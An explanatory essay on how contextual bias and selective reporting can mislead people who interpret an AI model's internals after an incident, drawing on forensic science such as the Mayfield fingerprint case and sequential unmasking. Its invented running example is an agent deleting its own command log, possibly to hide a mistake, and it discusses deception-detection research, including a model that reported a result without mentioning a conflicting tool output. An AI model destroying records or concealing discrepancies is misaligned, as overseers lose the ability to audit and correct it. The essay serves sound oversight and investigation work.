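# Contextual bias and selective explanation when investigators interpret a model's internals after an incident

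## What investigators look for inside a model, and how they can be misled

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain what a neural network does from the computations inside it. Researchers built its methods to study models in general, but investigators can also use them after an AI system has caused harm, to search its internal activity for an explanation. Because these investigators already know what the system did, they are exposed to contextual bias, the influence of case information on a judgement that should rest on the evidence examined. They can also choose from millions of internal measurements in a large model, which lets them build a convincing account from whichever measurements suit it. Experiments have measured contextual bias in forensic experts, but most of the argument that these problems affect people who study the insides of AI models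 is inferred from neighbouring fields.

The running example is an invented incident. A company uses a language model as an agent that can run commands on the company's servers by itself. An engineer asks the agent to free some disk space. The agent deletes a few dozen files, including the log of its own earlier commands, which recorded a botched database change that nobody had noticed yet. A week later, somebody discovers the botched change. An analyst reruns the model on the saved transcript and finds that a feature labelled "concealment" was active when the model wrote the delete command. The analyst writes in a draft report that the agent destroyed the log to hide its mistake.

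That may be true. How far the finding supports it depends on what a feature is and on where the word "concealment" came from.

### How a feature gets its name

A language model processes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every token, each layer of the network computes a long list of numbers called activations. These are the raw evidence, and nobody can read them unaided. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) classes activations as short-lived evidence that operators rarely save. The analyst in the example had to regenerate them, which works only if the company kept the exact model and the complete text it was processing.

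A feature is a direction or unit in a model's internal activity that researchers associate with a concept. The model's activations are a list of numbers, and a direction is a fixed pattern of proportions across that list. The more of the pattern the activations contain, the more active the feature. Researchers usually find features by training a sparse autoencoder. Its encoder turns the activations x into a much longer list of feature strengths f₁, f₂, f₃ and so on, none of them negative. Its decoder then rebuilds x as a weighted sum, x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …, where each d is the direction of one feature and b is a constant. Training penalises both reconstruction error and total feature strength, so most strengths are zero at any one time.

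*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) applied this method to Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet model. The largest autoencoder had about 34 million features, of which fewer than 300 were active on average at any one token. The reconstruction accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations, so the features may have failed to capture up to 35% of it.

The autoencoder outputs a number for each feature, such as feature 268,551, but doesn't name it. A person or another language model later reads the passages of text in which the feature is most active and writes a short description of what they have in common. *Scaling Monosemanticity* describes a feature similar to the invented "concealment" feature and labels it "secrecy or discreetness". The passages behind that label include a line about black-ops work and a remark about giving to a synagogue under a pseudonym.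 Either "concealment" or "tact" would also be a defensible label.

A feature's name can be supported by more than the passages that activate it. In OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), researchers looked for features whose activity rose after they trained a model on incorrect advice. One feature's activity rose notably more after training on incorrect data than after training on correct data. The texts that activated it most were quotations from morally questionable characters, so the researchers called it a "misaligned persona" feature. They then tested it by steering, which means adding a direction to the activations or subtracting it while the model runs. Adding the feature's direction made a normal model misbehave, and subtracting it reduced misbehaviour in models trained on incorrect advice. That is good evidence that the feature can cause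 the behaviour, but the name is still a choice. In the version of the model tuned for ChatGPT, the same feature is most active on prompts that ask the model to play an abnormal character, and someone who started from those examples might well have named it "role-play".

Features labelled as deception can also stay inactive when a model lies. In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) put language models in a game that rewarded lying about one's secret role. Most of the features that automatic labelling had tied to deception stayed inactive in most of the lies they examined. The samples were small and the authors call the results preliminary, but an inactive "deception" feature would still be poor grounds for concluding that a model was honest. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) gives its own feature labels about the right amount of trust by treating them as "brief interpretability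 anchors".

### Circuits, probes and descriptions in plain English

Investigators can't tell what a feature did just from seeing that it was active, so they look for a circuit, a set of connected internal components proposed as the mechanism behind a behaviour. One tool for this is an attribution graph, a diagram of how features are estimated to have influenced one another and one particular output. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) drew such a graph in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* for a model completing the sentence "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". Features for Dallas fed into features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features in the real model, the Texas features weakened. When they swapped in features for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

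For the log case, a graph could help investigators tell whether the "concealment" feature contributed to the delete command or merely accompanied it. But making the graph involves a good deal of human judgement. Researchers compute it on a substitute model that only approximates the original, prune the weaker connections, group related features by hand and name each group. Lindsey and colleagues describe the published diagrams as "highly distilled and subjectively determined simplifications". Even labels from published circuits can be imprecise. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) rechecked a component that earlier researchers had described as attending to the previous token. The previous token received the most attention in only 42% of 150 samples of ordinary text.

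A probe is a simple classifier trained on activations. To build one for concealment, an analyst would collect texts in which a model conceals something and texts in which it does not, record the activations for both, and fit a rule that separates them. The rule can then score activations from the incident for concealment. What the score means depends on how someone sorted the examples, which is hard to do well. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that it is often unclear whether the examples in earlier test sets count as strategic deception at all. Even a high score is limited evidence, because, as Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) stress in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, information that can be read out of a network need not play any part in what the network does. For example, a model that has just read the words "audit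 log" might well carry information about concealment because the two topics so often occur together in text.

The newest tool, the activation verbalizer, is a language model trained to describe another model's internal activity in words. An AI therefore supplies the interpretation instead of the analyst, who receives it already in the form of a story. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train a verbalizer to turn an activation into a paragraph and a second model to turn the paragraph back into an activation. Training rewards the verbalizer when the two activations match, which does not require the paragraph to be true. The researchers found that verbalizers make false claims about the text at a substantial rate, though broad themes are more reliable than details. They could check only claims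 about the text that the target model had read, and had nothing against which to check a claim such as "the model wants to hide its error".

AI may also take over the analyst's other choices. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, describes language models that select and run interpretability tools by themselves.

### Three errors in the log case

Go back to the draft report. Its author made three mistakes, and avoiding one of them would not have prevented the others.

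The analyst interpreted the feature in light of the known harm. A log had disappeared, along with its record of a mistake, so the analyst assumed that "concealment" meant hiding evidence. If the same feature had been active while the model drafted a privacy notice, the analyst would probably have thought of discretion. This is contextual bias. Confirmation bias, which is seeking, interpreting or weighing evidence in favour of what one already believes, tends to follow it. An analyst who suspects a cover-up looks for more features about secrecy and stops after finding some.

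A similar case occurred when Anthropic's researchers audited Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. They gave the model a sum whose answer was 491 and a calculating tool that they had rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. The verbalizer's descriptions contained references to deception, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues noticed that these appeared only at the token where the model gave its answer, and not in the tokens before it. They concluded that the model was registering a discrepancy rather than planning to deceive. An attribution graph supported part of this account by showing that the model had worked out 491 before it called the tool. An analyst who had examined only the answer token, as the analyst in the log case examined only the delete command, would have found "deception" next to a misreported result. The milder reading is also uncertain,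 because the graph shows where the number came from but not what the references to deception meant, and researchers who know the context can lean towards innocence as easily as towards guilt.

The analyst also reported one feature and left out the rest. With an autoencoder like the one for Claude 3 Sonnet, a couple of hundred features would have been active at the delete command, and some of them presumably related to file paths, tidying up, or doing as the engineer asked. Cherry-picking means reporting favourable examples and leaving out the others examined, deliberately or not. Narrative selection is broader. It means settling on one of several explanations the evidence allows and reporting the findings that fit it. The agent may have been hiding its mistake, following a habit of clearing old logs, or taking "free some disk space" too literally, and a different few features could illustrate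 each explanation.

Investigators cannot report and discuss every active feature, so they have to select some, and choosing the most active ones does not work well. Templeton and colleagues had their model name the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. The feature for the Los Angeles Lakers, which mattered to the answer, ranked only 70th by activity, and the one for California ranked 97th. Only three of the ten most active features were among the ten whose removal changed the answer most, though the researchers acknowledge that the example is "somewhat cherry-picked". Investigators have even less reason to treat a feature as the cause when they chose it because its label matches the accusation.

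Finally, the analyst never asked how often the "concealment" feature is active during harmless deletions. That figure is a base rate, meaning how often a finding or condition occurs in a stated population. If the feature is active in 90 of 100 routine clean-ups, its activity during the incident is almost no evidence of concealment. If it is active in 2 of 100, its activity during the incident needs an explanation. To get the base rate, the analyst would have to make the same internal measurement on a benign comparison set, which consists of harmless outputs produced in similar circumstances.

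The reference group used for comparison can determine which features an explanation names. Angdembay (2026), in *How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?*, studied language models that flag suspicious days in simulated workplace records. The misconduct there is a worker's, not the model's, but the explanations also take the form of a short list of features that are more active on the bad days. In one dataset, the five features first chosen were active on only 14 of 73 incident days held back for testing, and those days came from two workers. Changing the reference group replaced much of the list. In a second dataset, removing the chosen features impaired the model's predictions, but no more on incident days than on matched normal ones, which means the model was using the features even though they had no special connection with the misconduct.

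### Why an investigation is harder than research

Many of these problems can arise in any interpretability project. Incident investigations add further pressures, which matter more now that AI developers have begun to publish accounts of incidents involving their models, as Anthropic did in 2026.

The investigator knows how the incident ended and is therefore prone to hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome, once it is known, as having been more predictable than it was beforehand. In the log case, this would affect how the investigator reads the whole transcript. An odd remark the agent made twenty minutes before the deletion, which no one would have looked at twice on an ordinary day, would seem like a warning that the engineer should have caught.

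An investigator may also have only one event to study, and cannot swap it for one that is easier to explain. Researchers can choose their prompts and move on when a tool doesn't help. Lindsey and colleagues report that attribution graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they call their published cases a biased sample. If a similar rate held for incidents, which nobody has established, investigators would often have to report that the graph explains little.

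After an incident, people want a cause. The company has to decide what to repair, a regulator may be waiting, and insurers also have an interest. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) recommends that insurers encourage thorough forensics after incidents, but doubts that interpretability tools will be practical for this soon, partly because researchers disagree about how reliable they are. The needs of these groups also affect what counts as a good explanation. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) argues that the best explanation of a model depends on the concepts the interpreter already has and what they want to do with the answer. For example, "the agent hid its mistake" suits a reader who has to assign blame, while almost no reader has a use for "several hundred features were active and we cannot rank them."

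### What anyone has measured about the analysts

Searches of preprints, where most interpretability research appears, found no study that measures contextual bias among people who interpret model internals, though one may exist elsewhere. The claim that these analysts are vulnerable to this bias rests on analogy and some evidence from related research.

The nearest evidence concerns people who read explanations of a model's output. In *HIVE* (2021), participants who saw an image classifier's predictions with visual explanations tended to believe the predictions whether or not they were correct. *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* (2024) is more relevant because it describes researchers assessing a technical explanation. While judging maps of which words had mattered to a language model, they noticed that they rated a map highly when it marked the words they would have marked. This is an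 anecdote, and they did not measure the effect. It is also unclear how far a false account written by an AI misleads its reader. *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents* (2026) assumes that such accounts do mislead readers, but states that this is untested.

In a small study, *From Input to Output* (2026), two researchers experienced with sparse autoencoders independently labelled the same features. They chose the same one of three categories 70% of the time, with a kappa of 0.576 (kappa corrects for agreement by chance, and 1 is perfect). Context could plausibly influence judgements on which experts disagree this often, but the study did not test this because it did not vary the context.

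The missing experiment would not be hard to design. Researchers could give two groups of analysts the same active features from the same deletion, tell one group that the log held evidence of a mistake and the other that the clean-up was routine, and compare what they write. Forensic scientists have run similar experiments on their own profession.

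## What forensic science found about context and expert judgement

One of the best known of those experiments based its scenario on a real mistake the FBI made in 2004. Enough records of the mistake survived for investigators to work out which of the examiners' observations came from the evidence and which came from the suspect.

### The Mayfield fingerprint

On 11 March 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed about 200 people. Spanish police found fingerprints on a bag of detonators and sent images of them to Interpol. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (2006) reports that an FBI examiner marked seven points on one of the prints where a ridge of skin ends or splits in two. A computer search on those points returned 20 candidates from the bureau's criminal file, including Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer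 in Oregon. On 19 March the examiner concluded that the print was Mayfield's. A second examiner verified the match, and a unit chief agreed.

The FBI put Mayfield under 24-hour surveillance. It learned that he was a Muslim and had represented a convicted terrorist in a child custody dispute, but found nothing that tied him to the bombings. On 13 April the Spanish police reported that their comparison was negative. Two days later, without finding out why the Spanish disagreed, the FBI's examiners repeated that they were "absolutely confident". Agents arrested Mayfield on 6 May. On 19 May an expert appointed by the court agreed with the FBI, and that day the Spanish police told the bureau that the print belonged to an Algerian, Ouhnane Daoud. The court let Mayfield go home the next day, after two weeks in custody, and the FBI withdrew its identification on 24 May.

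Ten points on Mayfield's finger lay in nearly the same arrangement as ten on Daoud's, which is an extremely rare coincidence. But the FBI's chart of the match had 15 points. The Office of the Inspector General's *Assessment of the Causes of the Fingerprint Misidentification* checked them against Daoud's prints and found that the other five corresponded to nothing on his finger. In the Madrid print, those five places were blurred or ambiguous. The investigators concluded that the examiner had used circular reasoning, seeing details there because Mayfield's much clearer print had details in the same places.

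The seven points from the computer search are even better evidence, because the examiner marked them before he saw Mayfield's print. After seeing it, he changed five of them. He reclassified four, from a ridge that split to a ridge that ended or the reverse, and moved the fifth down by one ridge. The changes made the Madrid print look more like Mayfield's. Daoud's prints later showed that the examiner had been right the first time about four of the five. He evidently had the skill to read the print correctly, but he read it less well after seeing Mayfield's.

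The FBI examiner told the investigators that when he compared two prints, he always ignored his first coding of the crime-scene print. He therefore never had to explain why his first reading was wrong. FBI rules did not require examiners to write down what they saw before the comparison, and the investigators could reconstruct how his reading had changed only because the computer search had left a partial record.

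The examiners also relied on very fine details, such as pores and tiny dots between the ridges. The unit chief found one pair of dots "very persuasive", but they appeared in only one of Mayfield's known prints and were missing from another impression of the same finger taken on the same day. None of the fine details matched Daoud. The examiners had marked the ones that agreed with Mayfield's print and attributed the rest to distortion, which the Office of the Inspector General described as "cherry-picking". The whole upper left part of the print did not match Mayfield either. The examiners decided that it came from a separate touch, perhaps by another person, although the ridges ran consistently across the gap.

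The Office of the Inspector General found that the FBI's examiners did not know that Mayfield was a Muslim, or anything about his clients, when they matched the print to him, so the common assumption that his religion led to the match is wrong. His own fingerprint distorted their original reading. By the time the Spanish police objected, the examiners had learned about his religion and his clients. One examiner admitted that the laboratory might have looked again more sceptically if the match had been to somebody like the "Maytag repairman", a harmless character in American television advertisements. The Inspector General's investigators thought that knowing about Mayfield's religion and clients probably contributed to the examiners' failure to reconsider, but gave more weight to the similarity of the prints and the laboratory's overconfidence.

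The computer search also created a hazard. It looks through millions of prints for the closest ones, so if the true source is missing from the database, as Daoud was, it returns the prints of innocent people that are most likely to confuse an examiner. One fingerprint examiner who had spent 14 years on a board that investigated wrong identifications recalled 25 to 30 of them, and all but one had begun with a computer search. Calculating an error rate would also require knowing how many correct identifications began the same way. The hazard grows with the size of the database, as *Toward better AFIS practice and process in the forensic fingerprint environment* (Gibb and Riemen, 2023) also points out. An analyst who searches millions of features for ones about concealment faces a similar hazard, because the search will return the features with the most incriminating labels whether or not the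 model was concealing anything.

### Experiments on experts

A single case can't show how experts behave in general, and investigators had to infer what the examiners were thinking. Psychologists have therefore tried to change the context while keeping the evidence the same.

Dror, Charlton and Péron (2005), in *Contextual information renders experts vulnerable to making erroneous identifications*, did this with five fingerprint experts who had an average of 17 years' experience. The experts had agreed to be tested at some point in the following year, without knowing when. For each expert, the researchers found a pair of prints that he or she had judged to be a definite match in a real investigation about five years earlier. Two other experts, who didn't know about the study, confirmed that all five pairs matched. A colleague then gave each participant the old pair at work and said it was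 the one the FBI had wrongly matched in the Madrid case. The participants could take as long as they liked and were told to ignore the background and judge only the prints.

Four of the five experts contradicted their own earlier judgement of the same prints. Three now said the prints definitely did not match, and one said there was too little information to decide. The fifth still called them a match.

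Dror and Hampikian (2011), in *Subjectivity and bias in forensic DNA mixture interpretation*, studied DNA evidence, which has a better reputation for objectivity. A mixture contains DNA from several people, and an analyst has to decide whether a particular suspect could be one of them. The researchers took data from a real case in which several men were accused of gang rape. Two analysts had worked on the original case, and the researchers gave the same data to 17 others without the background (BlueSci, 2012). The original analysts had concluded that one suspect could not be excluded. Only one of the 17 agreed, while twelve excluded him and four called the evidence inconclusive (Your Expert Witness, *Fallible DNA evidence can mean prison or freedom*).

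This is weaker evidence of contextual bias than the fingerprint study. The original analysts may have differed from the other 17 in ways besides what they knew about the case, and Dror and Hampikian claim only that the context may have influenced the original analysts. But the 17 gave three different answers even though none of them had the background. When experts differ this much without any context, context could plausibly change their judgement.

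In both experiments, experts judged whether a sample came from a particular person. An incident investigator usually has to explain why something happened, which is a more open question. MacLean and Dror have extended the research to workplace safety inspectors, whose work is closer to an incident investigator's. Forensic pathologists also judge causes. *Biased and Biasing* (Dror, 2025) gives the example of a pathologist who has often seen homicides of children in the care of the mother's boyfriend. Given the same medical findings, that pathologist may decide between homicide and accident based on who was looking after the child.

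Cooper and Meterko's 2019 systematic review counted 29 studies in 14 forensic disciplines that demonstrate an influence of confirmation bias (reported in Curley, Breese and colleagues, 2025, *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions*). That range makes it hard to dismiss the effect as peculiar to fingerprints, but the count doesn't measure how often context changes a conclusion in ordinary work.

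### Eight ways for bias to enter

Dror sorts the sources of bias into eight kinds. The first three in the table below come from the particular case, the next four from the person handling it, and the last from human nature. The forensic examples are Dror's. The right-hand column is an untested application to the log case.

| Source of bias | Forensic example | Possible counterpart in the log case |
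|---|---|---|
| Data | A horrific crime arouses anger or sympathy | The transcript includes an odd remark that sounds guilty in hindsight |
| Reference materials | An examiner studies the suspect's print before documenting the one from the crime scene | The analyst starts with a list of "deception" features and looks for them |
| Contextual information | An examiner knows about the suspect's criminal record | The analyst knows that the log recorded a botched database change |
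| Base rate | A pathologist expects homicide because similar deaths in the past were homicides | The analyst's last few incidents involved concealment |
| Organisational factors | An expert works for one side in a trial | The company would prefer a cause that it can repair quickly |
| Training and education | Police officers learn to presume that a suspect is guilty | The analyst learned the job by studying deceptive models |
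| Personal factors | A detective was once the victim of a similar crime | The analyst already believes that such agents are dangerous, or that they are harmless |
| Human nature | People want closure and attend to what they expect | The analyst stops looking once the story seems complete |

Dror uses "base rate" in an unusual sense here, to mean what an expert has come to expect from past cases. That expectation may differ a good deal from the measured frequency.

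The suspect's fingerprint in the Mayfield case was reference material. An examiner can't compare prints without it, so the problem was letting it guide how the other print was read. Contextual information is often easier to do without. Dror cites a finding that fingerprint experts learn about the suspect's criminal history in over 40% of cases, although that history has no bearing on whether two prints match.

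The damage bias can do depends on how much discretion an examiner has, which Dror calls "forensic degrees of freedom". If a procedure dictates every step and threshold, a biased examiner and an unbiased one should get the same result. The FBI's examiner could decide which points to chart, whether a ridge ended or split, which pores were real and which differences counted as distortion. Each decision was defensible by itself, but he could make enough of them against Mayfield to get from ten points to 15.

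### When one person's bias reaches the next

Several people usually work on an investigation. If they work independently, they are unlikely to all make the same mistake, so somebody should catch it. Dror argues that this protection fails when they share information, and describes two ways this happens.

In a bias cascade, the same biasing information reaches several people. For example, a crime scene investigator learns that the suspect has a criminal record, which affects what evidence they collect, and then mentions the record to the fingerprint examiner. In a bias snowball, people who have already been influenced pass on their own conclusions as well. Suppose a DNA analyst knows that an eyewitness picked out the suspect, and so leans towards finding the suspect's DNA in a mixture. A fingerprint examiner who then hears about both the eyewitness and the DNA result is under more pressure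 to find a match, even though the DNA result partly reflects what the eyewitness said.

A snowball also leads people to count evidence twice. The strength of evidence is usually measured by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of a finding under one explanation divided by its probability under another. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the eyewitness's identification and the DNA result are each ten times as probable if the suspect is guilty as if he is innocent. If the two are independent, together they are 10 × 10 = 100 times as probable under guilt. But if the DNA analyst deferred to the eyewitness, the DNA result adds nothing and the correct figure is still 10, though a jury that hears both witnesses will probably think it has two pieces of evidence.

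In the log case, a cascade could start with an incident summary containing the phrase "agent destroyed evidence". If the company sends it to everybody involved, the person reading the transcript, the person labelling features and the person drawing the attribution graph all begin with the same suspicion. The cascade becomes a snowball if the person labelling features calls one "concealment" and, because of that label, the person drawing the graph groups several components under "hide the error". The final report might present the transcript, the feature and the circuit as three findings that support one another, even though the feature and the circuit depend on how somebody interpreted the transcript. This is a hypothetical application of Dror's idea, but colleagues do ordinarily discuss their work and label things consistently.

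### Why experience and good intentions don't remove the effect

Contextual bias affects even careful, competent experts because it comes from the way people normally process information. The brain uses expectations, largely automatically, to select what to attend to and how to interpret it, and could not otherwise cope with the amount of information. An honest examiner whose expectations have changed what he sees has no sense of having done anything improper. Experts often respond to this research by saying that they are careful and know their job. Most of them are right about this, and Dror does not deny it.

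Experience gives experts expectations that can mislead them in unusual cases. DiCiro and Sreenivasan (2025), in *Forensic Science-Based Model for Identifying and Mitigating Forensic Mental Health Expert Biases*, imagine an evaluator who has assessed thousands of people for faked mental illness and found that everyone who claimed to both see and feel their hallucinations was faking. This knowledge is useful in a typical case, but when a patient really does see and feel hallucinations caused by alcohol, the evaluator may not consider that possibility, which a novice might at least look up.

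Dror's experiment with Charlton and Péron shows that long experience is not enough to protect experts from contextual bias. Dror also says that experts are just as susceptible as novices, but the experiment can't establish this because it included no novices. Knowing about the danger was not enough protection either. The five experts had been told to ignore the background, and they believed they were looking at a famous mistake made by other professionals who had been too ready to see a match. That belief probably biased them towards seeing a difference. Dror adds that deliberately trying to suppress a bias can backfire by keeping the unwanted thought in mind.

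DiCiro and Sreenivasan describe the "bias blind spot", in which forensic experts see other experts as vulnerable to bias but not themselves. Experts who believe this have little reason to adopt safeguards.

Technical tools do not solve the problem of contextual bias, though people who study neural networks may be more inclined than people who study fingerprints to think they do. The FBI's search program worked as designed and took no account of who Mayfield was. It supplied a list of candidates, and people picked the wrong one and then found reasons to believe in it. Similarly, an autoencoder computes the strength of a feature in the same way whoever runs it, but most of the room for bias lies in what people do with the output.

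### How large is the effect?

The study of five fingerprint experts is the most striking of these experiments, but also one of the easiest to criticise. The sample was tiny, and all five experts received the misleading story, so no comparison group looked at their old cases again without it. Some experts might have changed their minds after five years anyway. The story was also unusual, since most examiners will never be told that a pair of prints caused an international scandal.

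Dror and colleagues anticipate the objection that their sample was small. They argue that if they had tested ten times as many experts and none of the additional ones had changed their minds, roughly one in ten would still have been vulnerable, which would be serious in a criminal court. This is a fair reply to somebody who doubts that the effect exists, but it assumes that the story caused all four reversals, which the design can't confirm. On the unusual scenario, the researchers acknowledge that they chose a strong influence on purpose and say that further studies should use subtler ones. Dror and Charlton later ran an experiment with six experienced examiners, which is described in a presentation to the National Academies as a replication with "more normal context cueing". That experiment addresses the unusual scenario better than the small sample.

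This experiment is less open than most to the criticism that its tasks are artificial, because the experts worked in their own offices on real prints and did not know they were being tested. The criticism applies more to studies of the public. Curley and colleagues recruited 195 people online, showed them short videos of someone walking down a corridor, and then asked whether a face belonged to the person in the video. Sometimes participants first read that the face did or did not match, supposedly based on the decision of someone exceptionally good at recognising faces. The researchers found that participants' own ability did not protect them from being influenced by these statements. But only one of the 195 qualified as exceptionally good by the usual standard, so the study provides little evidence about experts.

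Context also has very little effect in some conditions. In an earlier experiment that Dror and colleagues describe, an emotional context made university students more likely to see a match between two ambiguous fingerprints, but it had minimal effect when the prints clearly matched or clearly did not. A study may therefore find no effect if its material is easy, or exaggerate the effect on everyday work if its material is hard.

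Reviewers of the Mayfield case disagreed about how much the context mattered. The FBI assembled an international panel of seven fingerprint experts, who blamed the misidentification partly on the pressure of a high-profile case. They also thought that knowing the first examiner's conclusion had "tainted" the later examinations. The Office of the Inspector General, which had far more time and material, was not persuaded. It pointed out that the same examiners had failed to identify most of the other prints from Madrid, although the pressure to identify those was just as great. It also found no compelling evidence that the second examiner had deferred to the first, partly because the court's expert had reached the same conclusion without pressure from FBI colleagues.

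The first of these arguments is good, because if pressure alone produced matches, there should have been more of them. The second is weaker, because the court's expert was independent of the FBI but knew what it had concluded. He later described the moment when his mind "shifted toward agreement with the Bureau's identification". The similarity of the prints may have misled him, as the investigators believed, but we can't conclude from his agreement that knowing an earlier answer has no effect. The investigators themselves recommended blind verification, a second examination by someone who does not know the first analyst's conclusion.

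A more fundamental objection is that context can make people more accurate. In the face experiment, participants who were told that the face matched were more accurate, faster and more confident when it really did match. True information usually helps, and some of it is necessary for the task. Doctors read a patient's history before they look at a scan, and an analyst who knew nothing about the log would struggle to say anything useful about the agent's behaviour. Gibb and Riemen note that a fingerprint examiner needs to know what surface a print came from and what method made it visible, because both affect its appearance.

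But an investigation needs experts to provide new evidence as well as accurate conclusions. If the police are usually right about the suspect, a fingerprint examiner who always agrees with them will also usually be right, but will tell the court nothing new. Similarly, an analyst who reads the incident summary and then finds "concealment" inside the model may well be correct, but the company can't treat this finding as confirmation of the summary. The objection is therefore a good reason to give analysts the information they need for the measurement, but not to tell them at the outset what everyone else has concluded. Sequential unmasking addresses when they should learn the rest by releasing case information in a set order.

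The research strongly suggests that context can change what experts conclude from the same evidence. It does not show how often this would happen in other cases, forensic or otherwise. The rate in casework would be difficult to measure because, as Dror observes, courts seldom discover which convictions were wrong.

### Which of the conditions hold for model internals

The risk is greatest when the evidence is ambiguous. The five imaginary points in the Mayfield case were all in places where the print was blurred or unclear. Evidence about what a feature means is clearly ambiguous too, since the same passages can support both "concealment" and "tact". Some findings are much clearer. If suppressing the features for Dallas stops a model from answering "Austin", context is less likely to bias how investigators interpret the result.

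Wide discretion also makes bias more likely, and analysts of model internals seem to have more of it than fingerprint examiners. A complete rolled fingerprint contains between 40 and 100 ridge points, according to Gibb and Riemen, and examiners agree on the main types. A couple of hundred features can be active at a single token, and an incident can run to many thousands of tokens. The analyst decides which tokens to examine, which features to mention and what to call them, with no standard categories for naming them. The question is also less fixed. The FBI's examiner had to say whether one finger made one print, whereas "why did the agent delete the log?" could have many different answers.

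Analysts are also likely to know what answer people expect. A fingerprint examiner can study a print from a crime scene before anyone has named a suspect, but someone investigating an AI incident starts with the harm and usually needs parts of the transcript to make sense of the activations. In Dror's terms, some of the biasing information is in the data. That makes it harder to remove than a suspect's criminal record, though the analyst may not need all of it at once.

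The last condition is that mistakes stay hidden, and here the comparison is more favourable to AI. The FBI learned of its error because the Spanish police found Daoud. An analyst who wrongly reports that the agent wanted to hide its mistake may never learn otherwise, because no similar discovery can reveal the true motive. But the analyst can run a test that a fingerprint examiner can't. With a saved copy of the model, the analyst can suppress the "concealment" feature, run the model again from the same point and see whether it still deletes the log. If it does so just as often, that is evidence against the claim that the feature caused the deletion, whatever the analyst expected to find. If the deletions stop, the feature probably contributed to them, but the analyst still has to decide whether "concealment" is the right name for it. The forensic findings seem most likely to apply to that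 decision.

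## Deciding what the analyst sees, and in what order

In sequential unmasking, somebody releases the case information in a set order, and the analyst records a judgement at each step before learning more. The method would have required the FBI's examiner to record his first reading of the Madrid print before he saw Mayfield's, and to document every later change. According to Dror, the FBI's laboratory moved towards this order partly because of the Mayfield error.

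### Three versions of the procedure

The original proposal was for DNA analysis, where the analyst has to decide which alleles (variants of a genetic marker) a crime sample contains. A mixed or degraded sample can leave this unclear, and an analyst who already knows the suspect's alleles may then find them in the sample. In *Sequential Unmasking*, Krane, Ford and colleagues (2008) therefore proposed that analysts interpret the crime sample before seeing anyone's reference profile. The analyst lists the alleles, estimates how many people contributed, and judges how likely the test is to have missed some of their alleles. The analyst then writes down which alleles would include or exclude a person as a contributor.

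After that, the laboratory reveals the reference profiles in stages, beginning with anyone whose DNA is expected in the sample, such as the victim of a sexual assault. The analyst updates the written criteria, and the laboratory calculates how many people in the population would meet them. The analyst must not see a suspect's profile until this calculation is done, because an analyst who has seen it can excuse a missing allele as one that the test failed to detect. The suspect would then remain a possible contributor, but the statistic might be based on stricter criteria than the ones he met.

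The plan needs a case manager who knows the whole case and decides what each analyst sees and when. The case manager can choose and even supervise the tests, because the material a stain is on may affect how the laboratory should extract the DNA. But the person who interprets the results must not know about any confessions or eyewitness accounts. Krane and colleagues also suggested an information firewall, in case the manager accidentally reveals something.

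In this version, analysts could freely change their first reading after seeing the reference material if they documented the changes. Dror, Thompson, Meissner and colleagues (2015), in *Context Management Toolbox*, thought this was too permissive because a documented change may still be biased. Their version, Linear Sequential Unmasking, restricts revisions. They suggest that a laboratory could cap the number of changes at some proportion of the analysis, or let examiners add observations but not delete any. It could also ask examiners to state how confident they are in each observation before they see the reference material. The laboratory could then let them revise tentative observations fairly easily, but forbid changes to confident ones or send those changes to another examiner for blind review.

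A cap would probably have stopped the FBI's examiner, who changed five of his seven points. The confidence rule is easier to get around, because an examiner who wants to stay free to revise his observations can call them all tentative. The 2015 letter partly addresses this by treating a large number of low-confidence observations as a warning sign. It suggests that several examiners then assess the evidence independently and reach a consensus before any of them sees the reference material. Strict limits can also block valid corrections, because a reference print sometimes alerts an examiner to a genuine oversight.

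Both versions assume there is a reference sample to hold back. *Linear Sequential Unmasking–Expanded (LSU-E)* (Dror and Kukucka, 2021) extended the approach to expert decisions in general. Experts should receive only information relevant to their task, and they should start with the evidence itself. Everything else is then ordered by three criteria, with the least biasing, most objective and most relevant information first. For example, a pathologist would examine the body before reading the dead person's medical history, and a detective would watch the video recording of an event before reading an eyewitness's account.

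The expanded version is the best fit for an AI incident, because a question like "why did the agent delete the log?" doesn't involve matching one sample to another. But experts can disagree about how to apply the criteria. In *Evaluating the validity of testimony*, Otgaar, De Beuf and colleagues (2024) asked 52 legal psychologists in what order they would look at three items from an invented child sexual abuse case: a recording of the child's police interview, a transcript of it, and a statement by the suspect. Nineteen would read the transcript, then watch the recording, and leave the suspect's statement until last. Sixteen would watch the recording before reading the transcript. Some who preferred the recording called it the original and most accurate evidence, while some who did not start with it worried that the child's visible emotions would sway them.

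Otgaar and colleagues think the 2021 criteria favour watching the recording first. They did not ask the psychologists to apply those criteria, so the survey can't show whether people trained to use them would disagree as much. But the recording is arguably both the most objective and the most biasing document, and the criteria do not settle whether its objectivity or its potential to bias matters more.

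### Rating each piece of information

Quigley-McBride, Dror and colleagues (2022) turned the three criteria into a worksheet for casework. CSAFE, a publicly funded forensic research centre at Iowa State University, describes the worksheet in *A Practical Tool for Information Management in Forensic Decisions* (2025). The user names a piece of information and its source, rates the information from 1 to 5 on each criterion, and writes down how to limit any harm it might do.

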